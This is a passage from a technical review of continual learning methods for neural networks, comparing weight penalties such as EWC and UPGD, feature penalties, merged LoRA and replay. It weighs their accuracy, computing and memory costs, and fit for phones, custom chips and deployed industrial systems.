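### One weight, many concepts

Ning and colleagues argue that tuning the penalty strength can't fix EWC's accuracy. On TRACE with Gemma, a strength of 100 let the model learn well, but it kept only 89.6% of each task's score on average. A strength of 10,000 raised this to 99.1% but lowered the average score just after learning from 0.584 to 0.412. These results show a clear conflict between retaining old tasks and learning new ones, though they tried only powers of ten, so a somewhat better compromise may exist.

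They attribute it partly to polysemanticity, where a single neuron or weight contributes to many unrelated concepts. A weight that helps with German grammar may also help with arithmetic. EWC's score measures how much the weight matters but not what it matters for, so protecting it for one task blocks changes that another task needs.

To examine this, they used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents the model's internal state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. These features correspond to single concepts more often than neurons do. Each layer's dictionary had 16,384 features, and a typical neuron's output involved 500 to 1,350 of them.

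If the account is right, two tasks should be easier to separate by their features than by their neurons. Ning and colleagues took the 5% of features and the 5% of neurons most relevant to each task. Each feature or neuron pushes the model's internal state in a particular direction, and they used a simple classifier to predict the task from that direction. The classifier scored 0.87 to 0.88 for features and 0.50 for neurons, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

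They also estimated how much protecting one task restricts another. Protecting the neurons important to task A restricts changes along the directions those neurons write to, including changes to task B's features that lie along the same directions. Task B's features were 91% as exposed to this restriction as task A's own on TRACE, and 96% as exposed on MedCL. When they protected features instead of neurons, the figures fell to 43% and 61%.

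Both results are consistent with the account, but neither shows that the spillover causes EWC's losses. The spillover measure also defines what a task needs in terms of features, which favours methods that protect features.

### Protecting features instead of weights

Their alternative penalizes changes in the features. Let d be the average change in a feature's value since before the sequence began, and let p, between 0 and 1, be how strongly to protect it. Features that the current task hardly uses get a p near 1. The penalty for each feature is

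p × max(0, d − ε)²,

where ε is an allowance for harmless drift. With an allowance of 0.1, a change of 0.08 adds nothing, while a change of 0.3 in a fully protected feature adds 0.04. A "guide" term works in the opposite direction and penalizes the model if the features that the current task does use change too little. EWC is the special case with weights in place of features, Fisher scores in place of p, no allowance and no guide term.

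One version stores no old data. A second version builds on this by storing 200 old sequences per task, along with the model's internal states on them, and keeping the features stable on those sequences.

| Overall score | TRACE, Gemma | MedCL, Gemma | TRACE, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 0.524 | 0.477 | 0.564 |
| Feature penalty, no stored data | 0.539 | 0.501 | 0.575 |
| Feature penalty, 200 stored sequences per task | 0.559 | 0.620 | 0.601 |
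| O-LoRA | 0.627 | 0.509 | 0.602 |

Without stored data, the feature penalty took 1.88 seconds per step and used only 1.7 gigabytes of extra memory, most of it for the dictionary. The protection scores take up 197 kilobytes per task. The method needs a good dictionary, but the public ones for Llama captured only about 57% of the variation in the model's internal states, so Ning and colleagues had to train their own.

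Its lead over EWC was small in all three settings, and on Gemma it was about the size of the variation between runs. In a single ablation run on TRACE, the protective term alone scored 0.480, well below EWC's average of 0.524. Adding the guide term raised the score to 0.538. So protecting features instead of weights didn't beat EWC by itself, which weakens it as an explanation for the lead. A guide term might be worth trying with weight penalties too.

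The version with stored sequences did far better on MedCL, but more than half of its lead over O-LoRA came from one of the ten tasks, PubHealth, where it scored 0.862 and O-LoRA scored 0.271. This version took 2.26 seconds per step and used 1.4 gigabytes of storage per task.

### A hundred tasks

Eight or ten tasks is a short sequence for a system that updates every day. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization*, trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, on sequences of 100 tasks. Each task was to memorize the answers to 50 or 100 questions. The three datasets contained pairs of random symbol strings, invented facts about fictional things, and real facts that the model had failed to produce in five attempts. The test used the training questions without identifying which task each came from.

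They combined four mechanisms:

- SI protects the adapter's weights.
- Self-distillation works like Learning without Forgetting, with the model from the previous task as the reference.
- Replay uses generated text. Before each task, the previous model writes 300 sequences from a special starting token, and the new model learns to match its predictions on them. The system deletes them after the task and never stores a real example.
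- Merged LoRA adds each finished adapter to the model's main weights and starts a new one, whereas ordinary training keeps updating the same adapter.

Merging adapters allows higher-rank changes to the model's weights. A single rank-32 adapter can change each weight matrix only by a matrix of rank at most 32, however many tasks it learns. Merging a hundred such adapters can produce a change of rank up to 3,200, if the weight matrix is large enough, without increasing storage.

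Zhang and colleagues trained all 16 combinations of the four, with three random seeds each. The table gives the final accuracy on all 100 tasks for some of these combinations and for O-LoRA, which they tested separately.

| Final accuracy | Random symbols | Invented facts | Real facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 1.0% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| SI | 1.3% | 1.8% | 4.7% |
| Self-distillation | 3.3% | 2.8% | 6.6% |
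| Generated replay | 4.2% | 7.5% | 12.5% |
| Merged LoRA | 1.7% | 3.0% | 4.0% |
| O-LoRA | 1.8% | 5.5% | 13.9% |
| SI, self-distillation and merged LoRA | 6.8% | 18.3% | 31.6% |
| Generated replay and merged LoRA | 16.6% | 32.4% | 48.2% |
| All four mechanisms | 18.5% | 41.8% | 44.3% |

No single mechanism came close to preventing forgetting. Nearly all the methods learned each new task almost perfectly, so the low scores reflect forgetting. O-LoRA, which clearly performed best on TRACE, kept at most 14%. One reason may be that a hundred rank-32 adapters need 3,200 directions at right angles to one another, but this model's internal state has only 2,560 dimensions.

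Because the design includes every combination, it also gives each mechanism's average effect, which is the mean result of the eight combinations with that mechanism minus the mean of the eight without it.

| Average gain, in percentage points | Random symbols | Invented facts | Real facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SI | 0.3 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Self-distillation | 5.7 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Generated replay | 9.5 | 18.5 | 19.3 |
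| Merged LoRA | 5.9 | 14.9 | 20.5 |

Replay and merging helped far more together than apart. On the real facts, merging raised accuracy by an average of 32 points in combinations with replay and 9 points in those without it. This is plausibly because merging makes room for new material but does little to protect the old, while replay protects old material but runs out of room in a single adapter. With replay, self-distillation mattered less, and it usually lowered accuracy on the real facts.

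All four mechanisms together gave an average accuracy of 34.9% over the three datasets, compared with 1.2% for no protection. Zhang and colleagues call this combination their best method because it was the only one to rank in the top three on every dataset. Dropping self-distillation raised the average to 37.2%, but that difference is small compared with the variation between seeds, which reached 10 points.

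Even the good combinations only delayed forgetting. Without protection, accuracy on a task halved after one or two further tasks. With all four mechanisms, it halved after 19 further tasks for the symbols and 32 for each kind of fact.

### A penalty on the wrong weights

SI's effect is modest partly because it conflicts with merging. Suppose a rank-1 adapter for a single weight ends a task with B = 2 and A = 3, so that it adds 6. Merging adds this 6 to the main weight, resets B to 0 and gives A a new random value. But SI's penalty still uses the old values, 2 and 3, as its targets. On the next task it pulls the new adapter towards them, and reaching them would add the same 6 a second time.

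Zhang and colleagues kept the old records despite this mismatch. On the random symbols, SI and merging worked significantly worse together than their separate effects would predict. When self-distillation was added, some runs failed to learn the new tasks properly. The researchers found no such conflict on the two sets of facts.

Merging can be combined with at least some weight penalties. *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning* (2026) combines it with EWC for image models. Training took almost exactly as long as with plain LoRA, memory use did not grow with the number of tasks, and accuracy matched or exceeded that of other low-rank methods.

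Weight penalties were also at a disadvantage because Zhang and colleagues tried only one strength each for SI and online EWC, but several for replay and self-distillation. Online EWC alone kept between 1.0% and 4.5%. It also initially learned only 86% of the symbols and 89% of the invented facts, which suggests that its penalty was too strong.

### General ability and computing costs

Memorizing the tasks badly damaged the model's other abilities. Before training, it averaged 69.4% on four tests of mathematics and general knowledge. After training on the two sets of facts, the leading combinations with merged LoRA averaged 13.0% and 13.4%. Replacing merged LoRA with O-LoRA raised these averages to 26.8% and 28.8% and hardly changed how much the model memorized. After training on the random symbols, the average was below 8% with either method.

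The training didn't rehearse those general abilities. Each task involved ten passes over a short list of questions, and the generated replay was mainly text in the same format. Mixing in ordinary text might have helped, but the experiment didn't test this. With O-LoRA, removing the adapters at least recovers the original model, though it also removes everything the model has memorized.

Zhang and colleagues report how much computation their search took, but not how long any method took to run. The search began with 90 configurations and dropped the weaker ones after 10, 20 and 50 tasks. For each seed, this took 2,540 rounds of training on a task instead of the 9,000 needed to run every configuration to the end.

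Operation counts give a rough estimate of the compute each mechanism adds. Training a LoRA adapter takes about four operations per model weight for each token. Replay adds a second batch of the same size, which takes four more, and computing the previous model's predictions on that batch takes another two, for a total of ten, or 2.5 times plain training. Self-distillation adds two, which brings the full combination to 3 times plain training, while SI and merging add almost nothing. Writing the 300 sequences takes additional time because the model produces them one token at a time.

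By the same count, SI, self-distillation and merged LoRA together take about 1.5 times as much computation as plain training, while generated replay alone takes 2.5 times as much. The combination averaged 18.9% accuracy, compared with 8.1% for generated replay. A replay-free method was therefore more accurate and needed less computation, at least compared with replay using a single shared adapter. Replaying stored examples would probably work better than generated replay, since stored examples need no generation and always contain the right answers.

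### Are penalties "significantly more expensive"?

Atreya, Batra and colleagues (2026), in *When to Review*, state that penalties like EWC are "significantly more expensive" in continual pretraining, where a language model keeps learning from large amounts of new text, but they give no measurement. They left EWC out of their language experiments and ran it only on small image and tabular models, where they considered the Fisher calculation manageable.

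Those experiments timed both ordinary replay and the proposed method, which schedules each example for review like a flashcard, sooner if the model predicts it badly. With the same number of tokens in every step, ordinary replay took 10.8% longer than plain training, and the scheduled version took 14.7% longer. EWC added less time, 6% per step on Gemma, but the hardware and models differed.

The penalty's arithmetic is too small to be the problem in pretraining. At 4,096 tokens per step, as in this timing test, the ordinary passes take about 24,600 operations per weight and the penalty takes four. The Fisher calculation doesn't need the whole pretraining dataset. In *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2*, Šliogeris, Daniušis and Nakvosas (2025) computed it from a set of exam questions, then trained all 2 billion weights of a model on Lithuanian text. Each run took about four hours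 on eight H100 graphics cards. By the storage formula, the anchor took about 16 gigabytes, and each card has 80.

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) preserved the model's English performance on all seven benchmarks and improved its Lithuanian performance on five. The questions used to compute the Fisher information came from one of the seven, so that result is less independent. The experiments did not compare the method with replay, but they showed that applying EWC to every weight of a small language model is practical.

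New text is plentiful in pretraining, so old text can replace some of it, as old images did in Smith and colleagues' experiment. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 3 billion weights on 114 successive monthly collections of web pages. In one version, half of each month's training tokens came from earlier months. The total number of tokens stayed fixed, so replay needed no extra training computation. Combined with a learning rate that fell over the months, replay nearly matched retraining from scratch every two years, with 2.6 times less computation.

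Li and colleagues note that EWC and Learning without Forgetting took more time and memory than replay, but warn that their code for both may have been inefficient. They gave every method the same number of tokens and didn't count the extra time against either penalty. Both penalties still allowed too much forgetting of the older web pages, so a faster implementation wouldn't have changed the outcome.

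Replay can reduce accuracy in pretraining too. In the flashcard study, ordinary replay cut a 3-billion-weight model's accuracy on school mathematics from 77.6% to 6.8%, compared with 38.8% after plain training and 76.7% after scheduled replay. Atreya and colleagues trained each version only once and don't know why ordinary replay did so much damage.

The claim that weight penalties are computationally expensive holds when all the weights of a large model are trainable and the anchor doesn't fit in GPU memory. A penalty also needs at least slightly more computation than replay in which old text takes the place of new text, because that kind of replay adds almost none. The claim is wrong for adapters whose anchor fits in GPU memory. For these, EWC slows each training step by a few percent and requires a few gigabytes of memory and a Fisher calculation that takes minutes.

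## Time and memory on small devices and in step-by-step learners

The 7 gigabytes that EWC added on Gemma would nearly fill a phone's memory, but phones run much smaller models, for which the penalty needs less memory. Speed is often the harder limit, since many small devices have to train without a graphics processor. Most of the published measurements date from 2019 to 2022, and hardware has improved since then, so the comparisons between methods are more useful today than the measured times.

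### Sensors, boards and frozen networks

In *Exploring System Performance of Continual Learning for Mobile and Embedded Sensing Applications*, Kwon and colleagues (2021) ran EWC, online EWC, SI, Learning without Forgetting, iCaRL and Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's gradient method on a Jetson Nano, a single-board computer with a small graphics processor. On six sets of sensor data, iCaRL gave the best balance of accuracy and resource use while storing 1% to 5% of the training examples. Learning new classes took between a few seconds and four minutes. They considered this acceptable because a device can train while it charges, which allows much more time than keeping up with a live stream would.

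Most of EWC's running time went into computing the Fisher information. Much of that time was probably avoidable, given van de Ven's later results using only 500 examples for that computation. The phone timings and peak-memory measurements cover only iCaRL, so we can't tell from them whether a weight penalty would have needed less time or memory.

Continual learning need not slow down the finished model. *Knowing when we do not know* (2021) describes a single Bayesian model that learned four sensing tasks in turn, including speaker recognition and stress detection. It took up 5.1 megabytes, while four separate models took 4.9 to 5 megabytes each, or about 20 in total. Each prediction needed 252 million operations, at most 3% more than a single-task model. However, the model needed almost twice as much storage as similar non-Bayesian networks.

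In *Online Continual Learning for Embedded Devices*, Hayes and Kanan (2022) set a stricter test, in which learners receive one image at a time, process it only once and never receive the task identity. They froze a pretrained network designed for phones and trained only the classifier on top of it. They compared seven such classifiers but did not test weight penalties or isolation methods.

The table shows run times and storage for the smallest network, measured on a reduced version of a household-object dataset with one video for each of 40 categories. The accuracies are averages over five networks, first on the full set of object videos and then on 1.8 million photographs of scenes sorted by class.

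| Classifier | Extra stored values | Run time | Objects | Scenes, sorted by class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0 | 1,040 s | 89.8% | 2.9% |
| Nearest class mean | 0 | 1,035 s | 80.8% | 33.9% |
| Replay, 2 examples per class | 46,080 | 1,053 s | 93.7% | 20.7% |
| Replay, 20 examples per class | 460,800 | 1,052 s | 95.2% | 32.3% |
| Streaming linear discriminant analysis | 331,776 | 1,040 s | 97.3% | 39.3% |

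Replay trained on 50 stored examples with every new one but added only about 1% to the run time. Each stored example takes 576 values, the size of the frozen network's output, so the buffer holds those outputs rather than images. Replay can therefore reuse them without running the frozen network again. Nearly all the run time goes into passing each new image through that network, which every method has to do.

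The last method in the table stores no examples. It keeps a running average of the features for each class and one covariance matrix, shared by all classes, that describes how the features vary together. It was the most accurate on both tests, but replay did better when the scenes were in random order (44.1% to 39.3%) and slightly better when each object category had only one training video. Freezing the network makes both approaches fast enough that one can choose between them on accuracy. Hayes and Kanan didn't name the hardware, so the run times can only be compared with one another.

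### Replaying activations instead of images

Storing the network's internal signals also works when some of its layers keep learning. Pellegrini, Graffieti and colleagues (2019), in *Latent Replay for Real-Time Continual Learning*, choose a layer partway through the network and store the activations there, meaning the values that the layer passes on. In each training step:

1. New images pass through the whole network.
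2. At the chosen layer, stored activations from old images join those from the new ones.
3. Both continue to the output, and the backward pass updates the layers above the chosen one.

The layers below the stored activations must change slowly or not at all, or the activations will no longer match what the network computes. Pellegrini and colleagues froze the weights in these layers after the first batch of data.

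The test used 391 short videos, each showing one of 50 objects for 300 frames. Some videos introduced a new object and others showed a familiar one. The buffer held examples from 1,500 frames. In the table, computation is the share of a full forward pass needed to process a stored example. Storage figures use one byte per colour value for images and four bytes per value for activations.

| What the buffer holds | Computation | Storage per example | Final accuracy |
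|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 100% | 49 kB | 77.3% |
| Activations from a middle layer | 32% | 131 kB | 72.2% |
| Activations from a later layer | 14% | 33 kB | 65.2% |
| Activations just before the classifier | 0.03% | 4 kB | 59.8% |

The saving in storage is less certain than the saving in computation. Pellegrini and colleagues give 48 megabytes for the middle-layer buffer, but they assume one byte per value there and four for the last layer. At four bytes per value, the middle-layer buffer takes 197 megabytes, more than the 74 megabytes the original images would take. The researchers expect compression to shrink the activations by up to ten times with almost no loss of accuracy.

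Most of the five-point drop in accuracy at the middle layer comes from the stored activations slowly going out of date. This happened because the running averages in the normalization layers kept adapting, even though the lower weights were frozen. When the researchers passed the old images through the whole network again and still trained only the upper layers, accuracy came close to that of ordinary replay.

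Latent replay at the middle layer takes less computation than a penalty on the whole network. If a full forward pass counts as one unit and a backward pass as two, ordinary replay of one old image per new one takes six units. Latent replay takes 1 for the new image's forward pass, 0.32 for the old one's, and 0.64 for each of the two backward passes, or 2.6 in total. This is 0.43 times the computation of ordinary replay. Plain training of the whole network takes 0.5 times as much as ordinary replay, and a penalty adds to that. A penalty applied only to the same upper layers would take less than latent replay, at about 0.27.

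Pellegrini and colleagues also ran a weight penalty without replay, so their study is one of the few that compare running times directly. They used a desktop graphics card, and their times include testing.

| Method | Total time | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen network, protected final layer | 21 min | 57.0% |
| The same final layer, with SI on the other layers | 40 min | 56.3% |
| Latent replay at the middle layer | 41 min | 72.2% |
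| Streaming linear discriminant analysis | 79 min | 48.0% |
| iCaRL | 14 days | 15.7% |

Latent replay took only 3% longer than SI and was 16 points more accurate, even though it used about five stored examples for every new one. SI was no more accurate than freezing the network, which took half the time. The iCaRL result is weak evidence about replay in general, because the researchers had to adapt a method designed for new classes to a stream in which old classes return. The statistical classifier that did best in Hayes and Kanan's tests did poorly here, so its success depends heavily on the data or the network.

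Adding SI to ordinary replay improved accuracy when the buffer held 500 images, but with larger buffers the network did slightly better without SI.

### Twenty seconds of video on a phone

Pellegrini and colleagues built a phone app that learns to recognize objects. The user films an object for 20 seconds, which gives 100 frames, and the app trains on them together with stored activations from 500 old images. On a OnePlus 6, a 2018 phone, training ran only on the main processor and finished less than a second after the recording ended. The stored activations took up less than 2 megabytes.

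The app is this fast because it trains only the final layer and computes the new frames' activations while the user is still filming. Pellegrini, Lomonaco and colleagues (2021) also timed training more layers in *Continual Learning at the Edge*. The model started with ten object categories and learned five more.

| Where the old examples enter | Training after filming | Accuracy on old categories | Accuracy on new categories |
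|---|---|---|---|
| Final layer | 0.18 s | 97.5% | 65.3% |
| Middle layer | 167 s | 97.2% | 73.4% |
| Input, as images | 500 s | 93.6% | 79.1% |

If users filmed one object after another without a break, a new video would arrive every 20 seconds. The final-layer version would keep up easily. The middle-layer version would need more than eight times the available time, and the full version 25 times. The researchers suggest updating the final layer immediately and the deeper layers more slowly in the background. This suits an app whose user films an object now and then, but it wouldn't help with a stream that never pauses.

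The timings also depend on the software. In the middle-layer version, the forward pass took 125 seconds and the backward pass took 5 seconds, although a backward pass normally needs about twice as many operations. Better code for the forward pass might have shortened training a lot. Updating the weights took 37 seconds, so even an operation done once per weight can take noticeable time on a phone.

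### Compressed replay and spiking networks

Later systems were mostly designed to shrink the data they replay. *LifeLearner* (2023) compresses its stored examples and adapts the training code to each device, which let it run on two small computers and a microcontroller. Its accuracy was 2.8% below that of an idealized reference. It used about 179 times less memory than the leading earlier method of its kind and took 81% to 94% less time to run.

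*Replay4NCL* (Minhas, Putra and colleagues, 2025) applies latent replay to spiking networks, whose units communicate in brief pulses over a series of time steps. These networks can use very little energy on suitable hardware. An earlier latent-replay method, SpikingLR, runs each example for 100 time steps. Minhas and colleagues found that cutting this to 20 lost too much accuracy, but 40 could be enough. Fewer steps produce fewer pulses, so the researchers also adjusted the threshold at which a unit fires and lowered the learning rate.

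Replay4NCL tests a network that already knew 19 classes of spoken digits and then learned a twentieth. It reports 90.4% accuracy on the old classes, against 86.2% for SpikingLR, with training 4.88 times as fast, 20% less memory for stored activations and 36% less energy. The more detailed results are less favourable. Across the layers tested, the speed-up was at most 2.34 times, roughly what one would expect from cutting 100 steps to 40. In one comparison, with the stored data entering at the last layer, Replay4NCL was less accurate than SpikingLR on both the old classes (88.2% against 90.2%) and the new one (67.2% against 71.9%). The measurements come from a desktop graphics card, so the energy saving on a small device is still a projection.

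### Why one chip uses replay

A custom chip changes which operations take the most time and energy. *M2RU* (Zyarah and Kudithipudi, 2026) presents a chip design that stores a network's weights in memristors, components whose electrical resistance can be set and then persists. The memristors form a grid called a crossbar. Input voltages along its rows produce currents that add up in its columns to give the weighted sums, so the chip doesn't have to move weights between a memory and a processor.

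Zyarah and Kudithipudi considered all three families of methods and chose replay, for reasons specific to this hardware:

- Networks that grow need new connections, but the wiring of a crossbar is fixed.
- A penalty needs extra information about each weight and has to read the weights repeatedly. Every reading converts an analogue signal into a digital one, which takes energy and adds memory traffic.
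- Both approaches require frequent, precise changes to the weights, and each change wears the memristors a little.

They describe penalties as generally efficient in computation and memory, but less effective than the alternatives. They object that this efficiency doesn't carry over to a crossbar, where four simple operations per weight can require a resource-intensive reading. The argument about wiring applies to progressive networks and added modules. It doesn't rule out masks over a fixed network, such as SupSup's, though a chip would still have to store the masks and switch between them.

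Replay needs only a few extra circuits. A counter and a random-number generator do the reservoir sampling, and another circuit reduces each stored value from eight bits to four, which halves the size of the buffer. This circuit rounds at random to avoid a systematic error, so 6.3 becomes 6 with a probability of 70% and 7 otherwise. The design performs 15 billion operations per second on 49 milliwatts, and Zyarah and Kudithipudi estimate that it uses 29 times less energy than a conventional digital version. Its accuracy stays within 5% of the same methods run in software, and the memristors should last about 12 years under continual training.

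### A penalty with a moving anchor

Weight penalties are easier to run on ordinary processors, but a learner that updates continually has no task boundary at which to compute importance scores and save a reference copy of the weights.

In *Fast Spatial Memory with Elastic Test-Time Training*, Ma, Yu and colleagues (2026) add a penalty to a model that learns while making predictions. The model takes photographs of a scene and produces views of it from new positions and at new moments. Most of its weights are fixed after training, but each block also contains "fast weights", which serve as the model's memory of the scene. The model reads its input in chunks and updates the fast weights after each one. Without protection, later chunks can overwrite what the fast weights stored from earlier ones.

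After each ordinary update, Elastic Test-Time Training pulls the fast weights partway back:

new θ = θ′ − λF(θ′ − θ*),

where θ′ is the weight after the update, θ* is its anchor and F is its importance. The anchor then moves towards the new weight:

new θ* = βθ* + (1 − β) × new θ.

Suppose a weight has an anchor of 1.0 and an importance of 0.5, and an update moves it to 1.4. With λ and β both set to 0.5, as in the paper, the pull back toward the anchor is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1, so the weight ends at 1.3. The anchor then moves halfway to the new weight, to 1.15. If later chunks keep pushing the weight in the same direction, the anchor follows, but a single unusual chunk has a limited effect.

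The importance score is a running average based on how far each weight moved in recent updates. The EWC-like version squares the change, and the MAS-like version takes its absolute value. Neither requires a separate pass over the data.

The table compares anchors on videos of moving scenes. Every penalty uses the MAS-like score. Image quality is measured by peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, where a rise of 3 decibels halves the average squared error.

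| Anchor, with the input read in four chunks | Image quality |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 26.9 |
| Reset to the current weights after every chunk | 27.0 |
| Fixed at the starting weights | 28.3 |
| Moving average | 29.9 |

The choice of anchor mattered far more than the importance score. With the moving anchor, the EWC-like importance score gave a result of 29.8 and an SI-like one gave 30.0. This similarity fits Benzing's finding that the methods' importance scores have much in common. The fixed anchor resembles the one in the robot-learning variant of SI, which always pulls the weights towards their values at the start of the session, so a moving anchor might be worth trying there too.

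Less forgetting may not explain the whole gain. With the moving anchor, the model fitted its training videos slightly worse than without a penalty but did much better on new ones, so the penalty also reduced overfitting. The penalty can't simply be added to a finished model. A model trained to read its input in one chunk scored only 22.0 when the input came in four.

The penalty adds only about 0.1% to the operation count. Updating the scores, the weights and the anchor takes about 12 operations per fast weight for each chunk, while the ordinary update takes roughly 12,300 because a chunk contains 2,048 tokens. The added memory is more noticeable. The 12-block model in these tests has about 42 million fast weights, so the anchor and scores take around 340 megabytes at four bytes per value.

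### Slowing down useful weights

Elsayed and Mahmood (2024), in *Addressing Loss of Plasticity and Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning*, do without an anchor. Their method, utility-based perturbed gradient descent (UPGD), estimates how much the loss would rise if a weight became zero. For a weight w with gradient g, the simplest estimate is

utility = −g × w.

If w = 2 and g = −0.5, removing the weight would raise the loss by about 1, so the weight is useful. If g = 0.5, removing it would lower the loss by about 1. UPGD keeps a running average of this utility, rescales it to a number ū between 0 and 1, and updates the weight by

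new w = w − η(g + noise)(1 − ū),

where η is the learning rate. Useful weights therefore change slowly. Less useful ones change faster and receive more random noise, which helps to keep them available for new learning. The method needs no buffer, saved weights or task boundaries, and it addresses the loss of plasticity as well as forgetting.

UPGD gives useful weights fairly mild protection. It divides each weight's utility by the largest in the network, then applies an S-shaped function that maps 1 to 0.73 and 0 to 0.5. The result, ū, scales the weight's update by 1 − ū. This factor is 0.27 for the most useful weight and 0.5 for a weight with no utility, so the most useful weight still moves about half as fast as a useless one. UPGD doesn't pull the weight back toward its earlier value, so many small changes in the same direction could add up.

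The table gives approximate operation counts for a dense network, in which ordinary training on one example takes six operations per weight.

| Method | Extra operations per weight | Extra stored values per weight |
|---|---|---|
| EWC, one combined penalty | 4 per step, plus a Fisher pass after each task | 2 |
| SI | 7 per step | 3 |
| Elastic Test-Time Training | 12 per chunk | 2 |
| UPGD | about 11 per step, plus a random number | 1 |
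| Replay of one stored example | 6 per step | 0, plus the buffer |
| Replay of 50 stored examples | 300 per step | 0, plus the buffer |

For a dense network that updates after every example, UPGD nearly triples the arithmetic of plain training and needs more arithmetic than replaying one old example. It needs far less than replaying 50 old examples, unless the network is frozen as in Hayes and Kanan's tests.

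Elsayed and Mahmood tested UPGD on long streams of images, giving it one image at a time. The task changed every few thousand examples, and the learner was not told when. They compared UPGD with ordinary optimizers and with versions of EWC, SI, MAS and RWalk adapted to work without task boundaries. Most of these methods became less accurate over time on at least one stream, while UPGD maintained or improved its accuracy and matched or beat the others overall.

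In UPGD's test streams, each new task shuffled the pixels or reassigned the labels, and the main score was accuracy on the incoming examples. Reassigning the labels makes the old answers wrong, so a model benefits from keeping useful features but not from remembering which label went with which image. The results show that a learner can preserve those features and its plasticity without replay, but they are weaker evidence that it would still recognize a class it hadn't seen for a long time.

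## What deployed systems require and what they use

UPGD learns without being told when the task changes, but a deployed system must meet other conditions. Its memory may be fixed, it may not be allowed to keep old data, and its users may expect answers while it trains. Few of these conditions concern the computation in a training step, and they affect penalties, isolation and replay differently.

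### Changes that nobody announces

When operators of a particle accelerator alter the beam or the equipment settings, the control system can log the time of the change. But components also heat up and age, and the ion source drifts as its plasma changes. *Outlook Towards Deployable Continual Learning for Particle Accelerators* gives the example of SPEAR3, an accelerator whose beam orbit often needed retuning. An investigation found that the drift correlated most closely with readings from an ambient temperature sensor, so nobody could have marked the start of a new task.

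Parameter isolation suffers the most when task boundaries are missing. If training continues through an undetected change in the data, it alters the parameters that should have been reserved for the old conditions. A weight penalty that saves its anchor weights at boundaries keeps protecting outdated weights and never protects what the model has learned since. Replay with reservoir sampling doesn't need task boundaries.

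A drift detector can supply an artificial task boundary. Some detectors compare recent inputs with an earlier window of data, and others track the model's error rate. Inputs can drift without changing the right answers, so input-based detectors sometimes trigger needless retraining. Error-based detectors avoid this but need labels. A false alarm makes an isolation method allocate parameters to a task that isn't new. For EWC with one combined penalty, it mainly adds a Fisher calculation.

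Parameter isolation also needs the task identity whenever the model makes a prediction. A factory usually knows which product a machine is making, so it can supply the identity. A chatbot's users switch between subjects without saying so, and the system then needs extra forward passes or a router to choose the parameters. Weight penalties can run without the task identity, but their accuracy can be low, as with EWC's 8% on class-incremental photographs.

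### Fixed memory and forbidden data

A fixed memory limit most restricts isolation methods that add or use up parameters for each task. After 25 tasks, PackNet with 75% pruning would have less than 0.1% of its weights free. LoRA adapters, each 0.8% of the model's size, would add 20% in total. Many systems have room for that, but the total would keep growing with each new task. A replay buffer stays the same size, as does a single weight penalty that combines all earlier tasks.

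Whether stored examples or an EWC anchor take less memory depends on the data. The Spallation Neutron Source, an accelerator in Tennessee, records 60 waveforms of its beam current every second, each with about 100,000 measurements. At four bytes per measurement, that is 24 megabytes a second, or 2 terabytes a day. An EWC anchor for a network of 10 million weights takes 80 megabytes, the same as 200 waveforms, or just over three seconds of data. Replay wouldn't need to keep every waveform, though. The accelerator review notes that normal waveforms resemble one another, so a small subset may be enough.

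High data volume therefore rules out storing everything and retraining from scratch but still allows a small buffer, while a legal or contractual ban on keeping examples rules out both. *When the Cross-Silo Federation Goes Offline* (2026) studies factories that differ in what information they may release. Its experiments use proprietary data from ultrasonic metal welding, a joining process used in making batteries. The data consists of only 270 observations with 252 values each, about 270 kilobytes in all, so any computer could store it and the obstacle is permission. The paper offers different configurations for different disclosure rules.

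Penalties and isolation have their clearest advantage over ordinary replay here. Replaying stored activations, as the phone app did, is less certain to comply with a ban, because the activations still come from individual examples.

### Checking an update also takes old data

The advantage is smaller than it looks, because somebody has to check the updated model before releasing it. The accelerator review recommends testing each new version on data from both earlier and new conditions. A version that passes should run in shadow mode before it takes over, making predictions on live data while the machine continues to act on the old model's predictions.

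A replay-free method thus trains without old examples but still needs them for testing. If an operator has deleted all of them, nobody can measure directly what the model has forgotten. The operator could keep a small test set with permission, but a very small one gives an imprecise estimate. In the welding experiment, the test set has 36 records from the old classes, so each record changes the measured accuracy on those classes by 2.8 percentage points. For a model that is right 90% of the time, the standard error is 5 points with 36 independent records, and reducing it to 1 point takes 900.

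Some systems can also reject an update. *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (2026) describes a digital twin, a computer model that tracks a physical machine and helps to control it. The system applies a statistical test to each adapted version. After three failures in a row, it can stop and refer the problem to a person to investigate, because more automatic training may not fix it.

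For robots, Gao and colleagues likewise separate training from release, and release from switching the new policy on. These checks take time whichever family of methods produced the weights, and they leave some problems untested. *InCLAD* (2026), a benchmark for finding defects in images of industrial parts, covers many sequences of products but not changing inspection hardware, evolving quality standards or long-term drift in the labels. It warns that continual systems can accumulate errors if nobody monitors changes in production carefully.

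### Predictions that cannot wait for training

A system can keep predicting while it learns if one copy of the model handles requests and another trains. This takes extra memory and usually extra hardware. The accelerator review proposes separate machines for the two jobs. A model that must respond in under a millisecond may need a specialized chip beside the equipment, while training can run on an ordinary computer or a remote cluster.

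Some industrial systems can suspend predictions while they retrain. *Replay driven continual learning* (Sen, Goknil and colleagues, 2023) describes one such system, a pipeline for factory sensors that replays selected old data and has a policy for deleting data it no longer needs.

Keeping the old model running helps little if its predictions have become unreliable. The accelerator review calls the period until an adequate replacement is ready "ML downtime". That downtime includes the time spent gathering enough new examples, so a method that learns from few examples can shorten it even if each training step is slow. The streaming photograph benchmark counted only the delay from training.

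Suppose it takes two hours to collect labelled examples, ten minutes to train and one hour to test. The downtime is 190 minutes. Doubling the training time would raise the downtime to 200 minutes, an increase of about 5%. A method that needs twice as many examples would raise it to 310 minutes, even if training took no longer. Training time would matter more for a model that took a week to train.

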